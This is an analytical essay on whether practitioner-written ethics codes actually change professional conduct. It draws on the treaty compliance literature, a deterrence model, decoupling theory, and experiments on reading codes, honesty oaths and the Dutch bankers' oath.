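# When Do Practitioner-Written Ethics Codes Actually Constrain a Profession's Conduct?

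## What a practitioner-written code is and when it can be said to constrain

A professional code of ethics is a public document that sets out how the members of an occupation ought to treat clients, the public and one another. The American Medical Association drew up its first in 1847. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reports that every major engineering society in the United States had one by 1915, and journalists, lawyers, public relations consultants, software engineers and documentary film-makers have since written their own. Some codes only list the virtues a profession admires, while others, as *Ethics Codes* (Sampford and Breakey) points out, give detailed guidance on situations that come up in the work. *Professional codes* (Frankel, 1989) traces them all to the tension between a profession's wish to run its own affairs and the public's wish to hold it accountable.

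People disagree about whether these codes change anything. Critics have long complained that professions write them to win legitimacy with the public, clients and government while daily practice goes on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Testing that complaint requires definitions of the code and of constraint.

### Who writes the rules

A practitioner-written code is a set of conduct rules that members of an occupation draft for that occupation. In practice, very few members can be involved. The philosopher Michael Davis helped draft the software engineers' code that two computing societies adopted in 1998 and 1999. *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* (Davis, 2007) reports that a worldwide call for participants drew fewer than 60 names from a profession of at least a million. A ballot printed in magazines with perhaps a hundred thousand subscribers drew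 just over 60 replies. Ordinary members still influenced the text by striking out many of the more high-minded provisions when the drafters polled them.

Practitioners write such a code themselves, unlike law, which legislatures write and courts enforce, and unlike the rules of a licensing board, the public body that decides who may practise. But a state can adopt a practitioner-written code into its own rules. The ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA) writes the association's code, yet the association generally has no legal authority to investigate individual doctors and sends complainants to the state licensing boards. States differ in how they use the code. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Ethical standards* makes the 2016 edition the ethical standard for every physician the state's medical board regulates. In Maryland, under the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Ethics*,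 disciplinary panels may consider the AMA's principles but need not follow them. Maine is in between, since under the Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Medical Ethics* (2001) the code is "one of the primary sources" for defining ethical behaviour. The same text is therefore close to law in Alaska and advice in Maryland, and any effect it has in Alaska is partly due to the state.

Company codes and industry association codes look similar to practitioner-written codes. An employer writes a company code for its staff and can dismiss people who ignore it. An industry association writes its code for member firms, so those promising to behave are corporations with shareholders.

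The codes of journalists, public relations consultants, doctors, documentary makers and AI researchers are practitioner-written, as were the learned professions' old rules on fees and advertising. The chemical and nuclear programmes are industry association codes. AI companies' commitments are company documents, even when many firms sign the same text. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies made "voluntary commitments" and each agreed to publish its own safety framework. Anthropic (2023), one of the sixteen, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework", and it brought three new versions into force between late April and early July 2026. A company can change its own rules that quickly because it doesn't have to persuade a whole profession, as a doctor who wants a rule changed must.

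### Constraint is a counterfactual

A code constrains when it makes conduct different from what it would have been without the code. The evidence professions most often offer is that their members follow the rules, but this doesn't show that the code changed their conduct. Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties, and their work is the clearest guide to it. According to Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, if a treaty constrains, a state that signed it would, all else equal, have complied less had it not signed.

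A high compliance rate does not show that a code constrains anyone, because the code may forbid only what nobody wants to do. An accountants' association could ban members from burning their clients' ledgers and report perfect compliance every year. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make the same point about treaties. They describe a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras, after cuts to rehearsal time, play as few wrong notes as those in a better-funded district. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they signed undemanding ones. Downs and colleagues use "depth" for how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done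 without it. A code with no depth constrains nobody, though it can start to if a new client or a new technology makes the forbidden act profitable.

A code can also appear to constrain conduct when only those who already comply sign it. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In von Stein's data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, signatories had restrictions in place in about 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76%. This gap may not be the treaty's effect, because states choose whether to sign. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, nobody can separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the disease. An earlier analysis by Beth Simmons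 had adjusted for the measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein's model also allowed for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and on that model the treaty itself did little to constrain states.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint. They also objected to the strong statistical assumptions in von Stein's model and argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. They are right about the logic. Showing that a code's signers already behaved better removes one argument for the code's effect but leaves the size of the effect open.

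The timing of a code can also mislead, because a profession may write down a change that is already under way. Among states that eventually signed Article VIII, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% starting about four years before signature. In those last years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. Comparing the decade before signing with the decade after would therefore credit the signature with a change that mostly came before it. But the Fund pressed countries to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign, so the prospect of membership may have caused some of the change. Similarly, a professional body with a demanding entrance test could change the conduct of applicants who are not yet bound by its code.

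Suppose that before an association publishes a code, 20% of practitioners breach its standard in a given year, and that the rate is the same among those who will sign the code and those who won't. Five years later the signers' rate is 12%, and the association announces a fall of 8 points. But the non-signers' rate has also fallen, to 14%, perhaps because clients have become more demanding or a scandal has frightened everyone.

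| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Non-signers | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Difference | | | −2 points |

On these figures the association can credit its code with 2 points at most. The other 6 would have come anyway.

Even the estimate of 2 is uncertain. Signers and non-signers both started at 20%, but the signers may have been people who were about to improve faster anyway, in which case the code's true effect could be zero. The breach rate can also fall because offenders leave. If 20 of 100 signers breach the standard and nine of those 20 resign, 11 offenders remain among 91 members, which is 12%, though nobody's conduct has changed. The estimate can also be too low. If clients start to expect the code's standard from everybody, non-signers improve because of the code, and subtracting their improvement leaves out part of its effect. An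 association that opens a complaints office will also hear about breaches it used to miss, so its recorded rate may rise while conduct improves. Real studies of codes seldom have even the four numbers in the table.

### When a practitioner obeys

The comparison measures whether a code made a difference. Explaining why it did, or didn't, takes a model of the person deciding. A simple one, in the line of the economics of crime, is that a practitioner obeys a rule when

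C ≤ N + p × S

C is the cost of obeying, such as a lost fee or a missed story. N is the weight of conviction or habit, measured as the amount of money it would take to overcome the person's reluctance to break the rule. p is the chance that somebody finds and punishes a breach. S is the loss from that punishment, or sanction, which in professional life may be a published ruling, expulsion or the withdrawal of a certificate.

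This formula descends from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Becker writes expected utility as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence and f the money equivalent of the punishment. For somebody indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p × f, the gain minus the average penalty. Becker has no separate term for conviction. He includes willingness to break the law in a catch-all variable, along with factors such as the income available from honest work, though he notes that making people more law-abiding, for instance through education, would reduce offences. A separate term for conviction makes sense for professional codes, since most of them have few other ways to influence conduct.

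Suppose a consultant is offered a contract worth 100,000 that her profession's code requires her to refuse. If she signs, she has a 2% chance of a punishment that would cost her 200,000 in lost business, an expected loss of 4,000. She will sign unless her own scruples are worth at least 96,000 to her. The sanction alone would stop her only if the chance of punishment rose to 50% or the loss rose to 5 million. A professional association has no police to raise the chance of punishment, and it has little hope of raising the loss that far because expulsion is usually the worst penalty it can impose.

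A practitioner who follows a code is not necessarily constrained by it. A colleague whose scruples are worth 120,000 turns the contract down with or without a code, and one whose scruples are worth 50,000 accepts it either way. The sanction changes the decision only of people whose scruples fall between 96,000 and 100,000, and few people in any profession fall in that range. A code with weak penalties will therefore have little effect when the temptation is large unless it also strengthens N. Experiments are needed to find out whether reading or swearing to a code does that.

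The balance between p and S also matters. A 2% chance of losing 200,000 and a 40% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected value, so the formula treats them alike. But Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to the likelihood of punishment, while people who dislike it respond more to the severity. In the estimates Becker cites, for seven serious crimes in the United States, likelihood was usually the stronger deterrent. Consultants and surgeons may well differ, and fear an unlikely but severe penalty more than a likely but mild one.

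Exit, which means quitting the body that enforces a code while continuing to practise, limits S to what a member would lose by quitting. If the consultant can resign from her association, losing only prestige worth 10,000, then the threatened loss of 200,000 falls to 10,000, and 2% of that is 200. A gatekeeper, meaning any party whose approval a practitioner needs in order to work, such as a journal, certifying board, insurer, funder or distributor, removes this option. Gatekeepers can also raise p, because they can check before the work goes ahead instead of waiting for a complaint. If an insurer's questions would expose the contract 60% of the time, the expected loss is 120,000 and the consultant declines, whatever her scruples.

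C can also change. Luegenbiehl and Davis describe a code as a "contract between professionals" that shields each member from rivals who would otherwise profit from her good conduct. An engineer who refuses to cut a safety margin loses the job if the next engineer will cut it. If the next one would also refuse, the client has to give way and she loses little by refusing. This could work without punishment, which matters because engineering societies seldom expel anyone and most American engineers have no licence to lose. But it depends on other engineers actually complying, and Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code engineers did not generally follow would be "a dead letter".

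Luegenbiehl and Davis's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, unanimously advised against it because of the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them but reversed himself after his boss asked him to think like a manager. The shuttle exploded the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. Luegenbiehl and Davis treat the engineers' advice as evidence that their code's rule on public safety was a living practice. Perhaps it was, but engineers with no code might have given the same advice, and we can't test whether they would have. The episode does show a norm giving way when C was large, since the shuttle contract had earned the company $150 million in profits.

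Rules that require large changes in conduct need heavy sanctions, but the threat of sanctions can weaken the rules that members adopt. In a model of tariff treaties by Downs and colleagues, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, while even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Yet Davis warns that people who expect formal discipline may vote down provisions they would otherwise have supported, and that a code meant for licensing may have to allow conduct that a code meant for guidance need not. The software engineers kept formal discipline out of their code and left enforcement to conscience and peer pressure.

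Experiments on reading and swearing to codes test N, as do, for the most part, the codes of AI researchers. Press councils and public relations bodies test how much p and S achieve when members can easily leave, while medicine and documentary film test what a gatekeeper adds. Fee rules show the effect of a smaller C, because members benefit financially from obeying them. The chemical, nuclear and AI companies test whether p × S is substantial without outside pressure.

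## The argument that codes exist to win public trust

Sceptics of ethics codes argue that members of an occupation want the public to trust them and the government to leave them alone. Outsiders can see that an occupation has adopted a code, but they seldom see whether anybody follows it, and following it costs money. Sceptics conclude that the occupation will adopt a code and carry on as before. Sociologists developed most of this argument in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and philosophers have supplied many of the replies.

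### What the authors of a code want

The sociologist Magali Larson argued in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that an occupation turns its expertise into income and status by controlling who may sell it. To get that control, it has to persuade the state and the public that it won't abuse that control. On this account, a code of ethics is part of how an occupation persuades them.

Another sociologist, Andrew Abbott, compared different professions in *Professional Ethics* (1983) and found that all of them had codes, which heavily emphasized members' obligations to their colleagues. Earlier scholars had explained codes either by professions' work for society or by their wish for a monopoly. Abbott added that codes bring standing with the public and inside the profession.

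The first American engineering codes fit this picture. The electrical engineers' code of 1912 made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. It asked engineers to do little more for the public than help people understand engineering and avoid misleading statements. Luegenbiehl and Davis use the same codes to argue against the sceptic. They ask why engineers who wanted to impress the public would fill a code with rules about how to treat one another, including a rule against supplanting a colleague, which the public had reason to dislike. They are right that this looks nothing like public relations, but a rule against taking another engineer's job also limits competition, as Larson's theory would predict, so the emphasis on colleagues doesn't show whether the sceptic is wrong.

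A code written from a selfish motive may still constrain conduct. Frankel distinguishes codes that state ideals, codes that teach and codes that regulate, and argues that every code serves several interests at once. Drafting one can also bring members to agree on norms they had never discussed. A profession might start writing a code to protect its reputation and end up with rules that members use. The National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, has a board that answers members' ethical questions, and the board had published about 200 opinions by 1975. That is a small number for a national society, but some engineers were evidently consulting the code before they acted.

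### What outsiders can see

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account of decoupling, and it covers organisations in general. Society expects a respectable organisation to have certain structures, and one that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. If those structures don't suit the daily work, the organisation loosens the connection between the two. Managers inspect less and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". The people who draft a code may believe every word of it and still never check whether anyone follows it.

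Adopting a code is also easier than enforcing one. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's observation, from his 1988 book, that any occupation can develop a code. American engineers began adopting codes a few years after the American Bar Association adopted its own in 1908, but they copied neither the lawyers' discipline nor their licensing. Luegenbiehl and Davis count this against the idea that engineers were merely imitating lawyers, since imitators should have copied those too. Decoupling explains the engineers' choice better, because the public can read a code but can't easily find out whether a disciplinary committee ever meets.

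Sceptics expect a profession that enforces its rules to punish the violations the public has noticed. Abbott lists this dependence on visibility among the basic properties of professional codes, and Carlin's *Lawyers' Ethics* (1966) provides detailed evidence for it. Carlin combined a survey of New York City lawyers with the records of about 1,000 disciplinary cases that a state court heard between 1929 and 1962. From 1951 to 1962, the city bar's grievance committee received some 1,450 complaints a year and sent about 19 of them to court. Carlin estimated from the survey that about 4,500 lawyers were seriously violating the bar's norms, and that fewer than 2% of them faced formal proceedings in any given year.

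Excluding acquittals and automatic or uncontested disbarments, the court disbarred 64% of the lawyers whose cases showed signs of notoriety, such as press coverage or a public inquiry, and 38% of the others. When Carlin compared cases of similar seriousness, a gap of 15 to 27 percentage points remained. He concluded that the bar cared less about its members' integrity than about "forestalling public criticism and control". Some of the gap may instead reflect stronger evidence, which public inquiries turn up and which makes a harsh penalty easier to justify. A voluntary association, with weaker powers than a court that can disbar lawyers, would presumably find it even easier to ignore misconduct the public hasn't noticed.

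Outsiders can still hold a profession to its code by using its promises against it. Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, points out that members of a group with a published code can't plead ignorance of their obligations. Licensing boards such as Maine's can also hold doctors to the medical association's code. *A lawyer views ethics codes* (FineLine, 1990), which discusses journalists, argues that negligence law in effect penalises people for writing down high aspirations and rewards minimum standards. If a newspaper promises to check every quotation, a plaintiff could sue it for failing to meet that standard.

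But drafters know this too, and can respond by promising less. The American Bar Association wrote in its 1983 Model Rules that the rules were not meant to set standards for malpractice liability. Although the risk of a lawsuit makes a specific public promise more expensive to break, it also discourages professions from making one.

### What compliance costs

In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), the philosopher John Ladd argued that a code is useless to everybody, because good members already know what to do and would do it anyway, while bad members will ignore the code. He also thought codes were mistaken in principle. *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015) quotes him as saying that they "confuse ethics with law-making".

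Lichtenberg replies that few people are simply good or bad. Most would never do anything grossly immoral but will stray when the temptation is large and the harm seems slight, and their peers' disapproval is often enough to change what they do. She also thinks people go wrong because they have never described to themselves what they are doing. Her example is a professor who regularly makes passes at students and has never thought of it as a breach of professional duty. A code that names the behaviour makes that thought harder to avoid. As evidence, she cites the change in how men think about sexual harassment, but laws and public opinion were changing at the same time, so it's hard to say what codes contributed.

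Davis gives a more ambitious reply to Ladd in his 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which makes the code central to judging how engineers behave. The essay treats a code as a convention among members of a profession, the same idea as Luegenbiehl and Davis's "contract between professionals". Even a good engineer needs the code, because the burden of complying, which the sceptic treats as fixed, depends on how many others comply.

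Suppose a manager orders an engineer to approve a pressure vessel that she believes will crack. If she refuses, the manager can ask three other engineers to sign. If any of them does, she loses her job, which would cost her 150,000. If all three refuse, the company has to fix the design and she keeps her job. She would give up 60,000 to avoid signing against her conscience, and her engineering society won't punish her if she signs.

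| Chance that each colleague would refuse | Chance that at least one of the three signs | Expected cost of refusing | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 150,000 | Signs |
| 50% | 88% | 131,000 | Signs |
| 80% | 49% | 73,000 | Signs |
| 90% | 27% | 41,000 | Refuses |
| 95% | 14% | 21,000 | Refuses |

She signs if all her colleagues would sign, because by refusing she would lose her job and the vessel would go into service anyway. If nearly all of them would refuse, she can refuse at less risk to herself, and her refusal is likely to stop the vessel. Lichtenberg argues more generally that when many people act alike, each sacrifices less and each act achieves more. She adds that not everyone has to comply, and that some threshold is probably enough.

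In this example the threshold is about 84%. If the manager could ask ten engineers instead of three, it would be about 95%. A code that raised the share of refusers from zero to half would not change her decision. Davis's convention can therefore sustain good conduct that is already common, but it is much less help in starting it.

If the three colleagues always made the same choice, the threshold would fall to a 60% chance that they would refuse. A written code could help them act together, because each engineer could point to the same rule and expect the others to know it. This is the best reason to think that the document matters as well as the habit. But Luegenbiehl and Davis assume only that engineers generally act as their code requires, "whether or not they know it exists". If engineers who have never read the code refuse just as often as those who have, then the profession's customs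 are constraining them and the written code adds nothing.

A convention also makes a defector more valuable. If every other engineer refuses to sign, the manager has reason to offer a promotion to the one who will. Luegenbiehl and Davis answer that she couldn't justify taking it, because if every engineer made the same exception, they would destroy a practice she benefits from. This moral argument is sound, but an engineer who wants the promotion may accept that she is in the wrong and still sign.

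The Challenger launch shows how a company can get around the convention even when colleagues support an engineer's refusal. Robert Lund had his engineers' unanimous support, as Davis's argument calls for. But his boss could ask him to decide as a manager instead of finding a more pliable engineer. Luegenbiehl and Davis also imagine the boss warning Lund that the Space Center will look for a more agreeable supplier of boosters. To resist that threat, Lund would have needed engineers at rival companies to refuse as well.

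### Where the two views predict different things

If codes exist mainly to win trust, associations should write or tighten them soon after a scandal or when legislators threaten to act, and conduct should change little afterwards. If codes are conventions among members, new rules should appear when a new technique or harder competition starts to reward people who cut corners, with or without press coverage. The origins of the engineers' codes are ambiguous. The electrical engineers voted to write theirs in 1906 after an address by their president, and the bar's example probably encouraged them. A scandal can also alert members to a problem they sincerely want to fix, so timing is weak evidence without a measure of conduct.

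Vague wording is another clue, since the sceptic expects rules to be precise where they are easy to follow and vague where they are burdensome. As Lichtenberg notes, the American Medical Association's 1989 principles condemned "sexual misconduct" without defining it, so any doctor could assume the term didn't apply to him. By 1994 the association had specified that the term included sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship. An association concerned only with appearances had little reason to make that change unless outsiders had started to complain about the vagueness.

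The engineers' code, by contrast, became less specific. In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers told its members to guard against dangers to life and limb on any work for which they were responsible. Its later code protected "the public", which may or may not include a client's own employees, such as the Challenger astronauts. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that the drafters may have thought the old rule redundant or too demanding. The sceptic would favour the second explanation. Another, more mundane reason for vagueness is that members who disagree about details can still vote for a general principle.

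Disciplinary records provide a third test, because a profession protecting its image should punish marginal members and spare prominent ones. In Carlin's data, graduates of the full-time university law schools made up 28% of the lawyers whose survey answers marked them as violators, but only 11% of those the court disciplined. The comparison is rough, since the disciplinary cases go back to 1929 and the survey doesn't. Once a case reached the court, a lawyer's school made no difference to the severity of the punishment, so any favouritism must have come earlier, when clients decided whether to complain and the committee decided which complaints to pursue. Carlin had no information on how the committee chose. Lawyers with insecure practices also broke the rules more often, so a test of this prediction has to compare the punished lawyers with all violators.

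The last test is what happens after an association rules against a member. On the sceptic's account, the member can resign and carry on working, and an association that expects this will avoid ruling against members it wants to keep. Davis argues in *Ethics and engineering* that people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers, whether or not they have promised to follow it. Resigning therefore doesn't release them, and their colleagues should go on holding them to the code. Carlin found some sign of this among lawyers. He asked 31 of them what they might do about a colleague whose unethical conduct they disapproved of, and 28 chose to stop referring work to him, while only nine chose to report him to the bar association. A lawyer who resigned from the association could still lose referrals in this way. It would count against Davis's account if members regularly quit after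 an adverse ruling and kept the same clients, colleagues and income.

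## Does reading or swearing to a code change what people do?

When members can resign without losing clients and nobody checks their work in advance, a code has to work mainly by raising N, the weight of a practitioner's own scruples. Experiments can test whether it does by randomly choosing who sees the code, which avoids the selection problem in the treaty studies.

### Reading a code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran this kind of experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical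 standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, or answered that they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) and 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%) were willing to write software like this.

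These groups are too small to rule out a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of producing a significant result, the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points and the students' by about 35. On the Volkswagen question, the figures are consistent with anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to a 24-point rise. The experiment makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it can't exclude an effect of 5 or 10 points, which would be well worth having because a code costs almost nothing to hand out. McNamara and colleagues accept that more participants might have yielded significant results.

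Members of the control group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that general appeal. Also, 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code.

A bigger limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. Nobody lost a job or a bonus by giving the ethical answer, so C was zero. The experiment can show whether a code changes what people think they would do, but not whether they would do it under pressure. A code might also affect conduct without changing stated intentions. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined over 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work and found that several factors predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted their intentions.

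McNamara and colleagues did find one difference. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. They suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case may work better than a code. That is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who knew it may have been more careful to begin with.

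### Company codes and the managers behind them

There is much more research on company codes, which ought to have more effect than a voluntary association's because employees can be dismissed for breaking them. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies and found that their results disagreed. Codes had a positive effect in 35% of the studies, a weak one in 16% and no significant one in 33%, while 14% gave mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

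The tally doesn't show that codes work in a third of companies, because it gives a small classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of thousands, and studies with too few participants can miss a real effect. The studies also differed in what they counted as a code (a list of corporate values or specific rules) and in the outcome they measured (such as fraud or the company's reputation). One study tested whether codes promoted social diversity without checking whether they mentioned it.

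Results also depend on the source of the data. Kaptein and Schwartz found that 61% of the studies relied on people's impressions of conduct at their workplace, and that questionnaires generally gave more favorable results than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that anyone's conduct had changed. Studies of students were more negative, perhaps because most measured decisions minutes after participants had read a code for the first time.

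Only four of the studies used more or less objective records. One compared the civil actions that federal regulators had brought against American manufacturers with and without codes, and found a slight, non-significant difference. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that this comparison could mislead, because a company that fears prosecution has an extra reason to adopt a code, and one that has published a code may be an easier target for regulators. At Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after a code came in. Without a similar company for comparison, no one can tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway.

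A boss can also have more influence than a code. In a 1982 experiment, participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report and wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some read that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and the others read that the code didn't cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. The experimenters concluded that codes don't really work. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the result shows only that the manager had more influence than the code. They are right, but most practitioners have a manager or a paying client, so a code with less influence than that person will seldom matter. Robert Lund's reversal before the Challenger launch is an example.

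Management can also help a code work. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined whether a company had a code, along with five other factors: the code's content, how often the company communicated it, how well it did so, and how far senior and local managers built it into the organisation. Together these explained 32% of observed unethical behaviour, while having a code explained very little by itself. In an earlier version, *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (2009), Kaptein argued that a company that only distributes a code can't assume anyone reads it, and that staff may dismiss it as window dressing if they never hear about it again.

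The factors "explained" about a third of the variation in misconduct in the statistical sense, which does not mean they prevented a third of it. Companies whose managers talk about the code every month probably also hire more carefully and supervise more closely, and those habits could reduce misconduct without any code. Kaptein's result therefore supports the claim that a code alone does little more strongly than the claim that communication and support would make it work. He also found that codes became counterproductive under some conditions, possibly in part because employees see a code that management doesn't visibly support as a sign of distrust, or as a way for managers to protect themselves if somebody breaks the law.

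Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more favourable to codes. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) found that codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. This is compatible with Kaptein's finding, since a statistically significant effect can still be small. But the meta-analysis includes studies of intentions and judgements as well as conduct, and combining studies can't remove a bias that most of them share.

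Limited evidence suggests that enforcement improves conduct. In a classroom exercise with business students that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, codes affected decisions only when they came with sanctions. According to *Good apples in good barrels*, meta-analysis suggests that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but few studies were available. The same paper reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, the formula C ≤ N + p × S is too simple, because it assumes that a penalty of a given size adds the same amount for everybody. Enforcement may work partly by showing people who already want to behave well that the rules are serious, and it may have less effect on less conscientious people, who need it most.

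### Promising to be honest

Members of a profession often sign or swear to a code when they join its association or take a job. In principle, a promise makes it harder to cheat and still think well of oneself. Earlier research offers weak support for this. A meta-analysis of 124 effects found that oaths, pledges and honour codes increased honesty by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect that shrank to as little as 0.14 after correction for journals' preference for positive results. Field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud gave mixed or null findings. Cases of research fraud have also damaged confidence in the literature.

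Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested the idea on a far larger scale, with 21,506 people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their earnings, and paid a 35% "tax" on the reported amount to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. From 98 suggested oaths, the researchers tested the 20 they thought most promising, along with a plain baseline oath and a group that swore nothing. Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, the share of actual income that people reported, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

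The 2024 preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* gives the wording of every oath and the share of people who under-reported after each. The table shows a selection.

| What the oath said | Share who under-reported |
|---|---|
| No oath | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information in this study | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 18.5% |
| Misreporting is forbidden in this study | 21.5% |
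| Dishonest reporting is a fraudulent way to get undeserved money | 22.2% |
| Dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 22.2% |
| Swearing upon one's honour | 28.1% |
| Being an honest person | 27.8% |
| Earning the trust of fellow citizens | 28.8% |

The most effective wordings made it clearer what counted as dishonest by naming the act, saying that it was forbidden or describing the harm it did. Oaths that appealed to honour, character or trust did little better than no oath. Professions tend to put such appeals in the preambles of their codes, and the experiment suggests that this part is the least likely to change conduct. The American Medical Association moved towards the more effective wording when it defined sexual misconduct.

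The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. None of the 20 special wordings beat the plain oath by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also did not test the same sentences without a promise attached, so the information alone may have produced the effect. Drafters will also find it hard to predict which wording will work, since the researchers' own predictions had almost no correlation with the results (0.07).

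The most effective oath cut the share of people who cheated by about 13 points. McNamara and colleagues' experiment with 105 professionals would have detected a fall that large only about one time in three. Their null result is therefore compatible with the oath experiment, although the two studies also differ in their participants, text and kind of decision.

The main reason for caution about applying the result to professions is that the temptation was so small. The average participant owed between 20 and 25 pence in tax, so a complete lie could gain only that much. Nobody punished under-reporting, so the oaths must have worked through N, but they only had to add a few pence to it. The consultant tempted by the 100,000 contract would need vastly stronger scruples, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a sentence on a screen could supply them. The result may apply better to small,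 frequent temptations, such as padding an expense claim or rounding up billable hours.

The timing of an oath may matter too. People who swore immediately before reporting their income complied more (87.4%) than those who swore before the sorting task (85.0%). The gap is small, but the delay was only the length of a short online task, whereas a professional may have signed a code ten years before the decision it is supposed to affect.

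### Bankers under oath

After the financial crisis, the Dutch government required senior bank executives to swear an oath from 2013, and it extended the requirement to all bank employees from January 2015. The oath includes a promise to balance everyone's interests while putting the customer's at the centre. An independent foundation can discipline those who break it. The state imposed the oath, so it is not a practitioner-written code. Leiden Law Blog's *I do solemnly swear* argues that the oath makes existing legal duties no more binding, though it might make bankers more aware of them.

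Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks between August 2019 and March 2020. Each actor asked for advice about an €8,000 car loan and mentioned having €12,000 in savings and no plans for the money. A Dutch institute for household finance recommends that someone in that position keep an emergency reserve of €3,800, which leaves €8,200, enough to buy the car. Loans cost far more than savings earn, so the better advice was to use the savings, but the bank stood to gain from the loan.

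At a third of the branches, the actors presented only this problem. At another third, they first said they had heard that every bank employee takes an oath, and asked what it was for. At the rest, they complained that their own bank cared more about profit than about customers, and asked how this one protected customers' interests.

Without a reminder, 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. The share was 29.9% after a customer mentioned the oath and 35.8% after the complaint about profits, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Mentioning the oath therefore seems to have reduced the share, but with 67 advisers in each group, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points.

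Most of the change also came from advisers becoming neutral. The share who favoured neither option rose from 4.5% to 17.9%, while only two more advisers out of 67 favoured the savings. Customers who mentioned the oath got less of a sales pitch but mostly did not get better advice. The average strength with which advisers recommended the loan over the savings did not change significantly. Dutch policy experts, whom Weitzel and Kirchler surveyed before the results were known, had expected the reminder to cut the share of advisers pushing the loan from 63.1% to 36.9%.

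The experiment can't show what swearing the oath achieved, because the law already required all the advisers to swear it and there was no unsworn group for comparison. If the oath reduced loan-pushing in 2015, the 46.3% is what remained afterwards. The result also doesn't isolate conviction. A customer who brings up the oath might remind an adviser of a promise, but may also seem like someone who knows the rules and would complain, so the reminder could have raised p as well as N. The question about customers' interests raised the same moral issue with less of a hint that the customer knew about the oath, and its weaker effect fits either explanation.

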